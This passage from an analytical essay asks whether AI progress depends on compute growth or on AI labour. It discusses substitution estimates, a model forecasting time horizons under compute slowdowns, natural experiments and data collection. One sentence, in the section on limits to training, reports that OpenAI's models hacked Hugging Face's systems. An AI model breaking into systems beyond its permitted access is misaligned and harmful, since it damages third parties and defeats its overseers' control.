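| 1 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| 2.58 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 3.3× |

Questions about doubling could show whether labour and compute are close to perfect complements, but not whether σ is 1 or 2.58, because the right answers are almost the same in both cases. The question about ten times as many researchers would separate these cases much better, but managers have no experience of such a change. They may also exaggerate the value of whatever they hope to get in the next budget, so an outsider should ask the questions and keep the answers anonymous.

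### A slowdown in compute growth

Companies may never run large experiments of this kind, but events could still change one input. The most useful such event would be a slowdown in compute growth. AI progress should slow almost as much if it depends mainly on compute, but less if AI labour can keep improving algorithms with few additional chips.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled the first possibility. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to

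dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

This is Cunningham and colleagues' equation for algorithmic efficiency (A), with experiment compute (E) in place of research effort. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which time horizons lengthen when training compute rises by 1%. In the brackets, the 1 represents larger training runs, and λ/β, the return to research, represents the algorithms people find with more experiments. With the paper's estimates of 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, the logarithm of time horizons grows about 0.9 times as fast as the logarithm of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

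Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked one part of this model with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained with almost the same methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. The slope flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because their developers had not increased model size and training data together. The result supports the assumed link between compute and time horizons, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute.

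They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

This result depends largely on the assumption about experiment compute, which leaves no way for AI labour to make up for slower compute growth. Another version in the paper adds human researchers, whose number keeps growing at its old rate. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, but this version still leaves out AI labour.

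Recent data fit the model poorly. It assumes that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, with horizons doubling every seven months. METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. If the growth rate of time horizons were strictly proportional to that of compute, compute growth would have had to rise from, say, 3.3-fold a year to about 10-fold. No public record shows such an increase. The model could still be right about the long run if reasoning models temporarily sped up progress, but something other than compute growth must explain the recent pace.

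If compute growth slowed, the explanations could be compared by how much AI progress slowed with it. As a rough example, suppose that training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold, and that the growth of all compute halves on a logarithmic scale, to about 2.1-fold a year. Overall progress would eventually slow by 50% if algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, but by only 23% if AI labour keeps algorithms improving at their old pace.

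A fall near 23% would be strong evidence that research no longer needs rapid growth in compute. A fall near 50% would be harder to interpret because AI agents also run on chips, so a shortage could cut both the experiments and the AI labour that would have replaced them. Companies might protect research by moving chips away from customers, in which case growth in experiment compute would slow less than growth in total compute.

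The cause of the slowdown also matters. If investors withdrew because new models had disappointed them, slow progress would have caused the fall in spending. Late power connections or local opposition to a data centre would make a better test, since they have little to do with how well research is going. It would be best to compare a company whose data centre opened late with a similar one whose centre opened on time. Researchers would have to follow both for many months, because new chips take time to affect released models.

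Limits on training could provide another test. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have urged slower development. If companies agreed to limit training compute but kept their experiments and agents running, further gains would have to come mostly from algorithms. We would learn much less from a pause that also restricted agents, so companies would need to publish exactly what they had stopped.

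### Who can collect the data, and who could distort them

Outsiders can already track chip rental prices, released models' benchmark scores and, roughly, total computing power. They can estimate staff numbers from professional networking sites, as Chan and colleagues point out, and might be able to use information from data suppliers to estimate spending on data. They can also measure algorithmic efficiency in open models whose developers disclose their training compute. Together, these figures can show whether an industry-wide surge in investment came before a speed-up, but not what happened inside any one company.

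Only the companies can supply the most useful figures: experiment compute, inference compute for research, the number of people who do research, and unreleased models' scores. Anthropic's move to the stock market should help a little, because listed companies have to publish audited accounts. But a total for research spending wouldn't show how much went on agents and how much on experiments.

The automation index is among the easiest measures to distort. A company can raise it by letting agents do more trivial work, choosing a different sample of records or changing how it judges whether AI led a task. Staff surveys have similar problems. Spending shares leave less room for judgement, but companies could still choose how to classify the spending. For example, when an agent starts a training run, the chips that run the agent should count as inference and those that do the training as experiment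 compute. A company could also lower its pretraining loss on a shared test by training on similar text.

Companies might overstate their automation to impress customers and investors, while Chan and colleagues warn that they might understate it to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent organisations check the figures, and that governments collect the most sensitive ones in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Those totals would protect commercial secrets but hide the differences between companies that could help to identify the cause.

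Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. These evaluators could publish growth rates for compute instead of amounts. If they reported that a company's experiment compute had grown fourfold in a year and its inference compute for research 20-fold, rivals would learn little about its methods. Outsiders could then test whether Anthropic's supply of research chips grew as quickly as Tadepalli assumes in dividing the credit.
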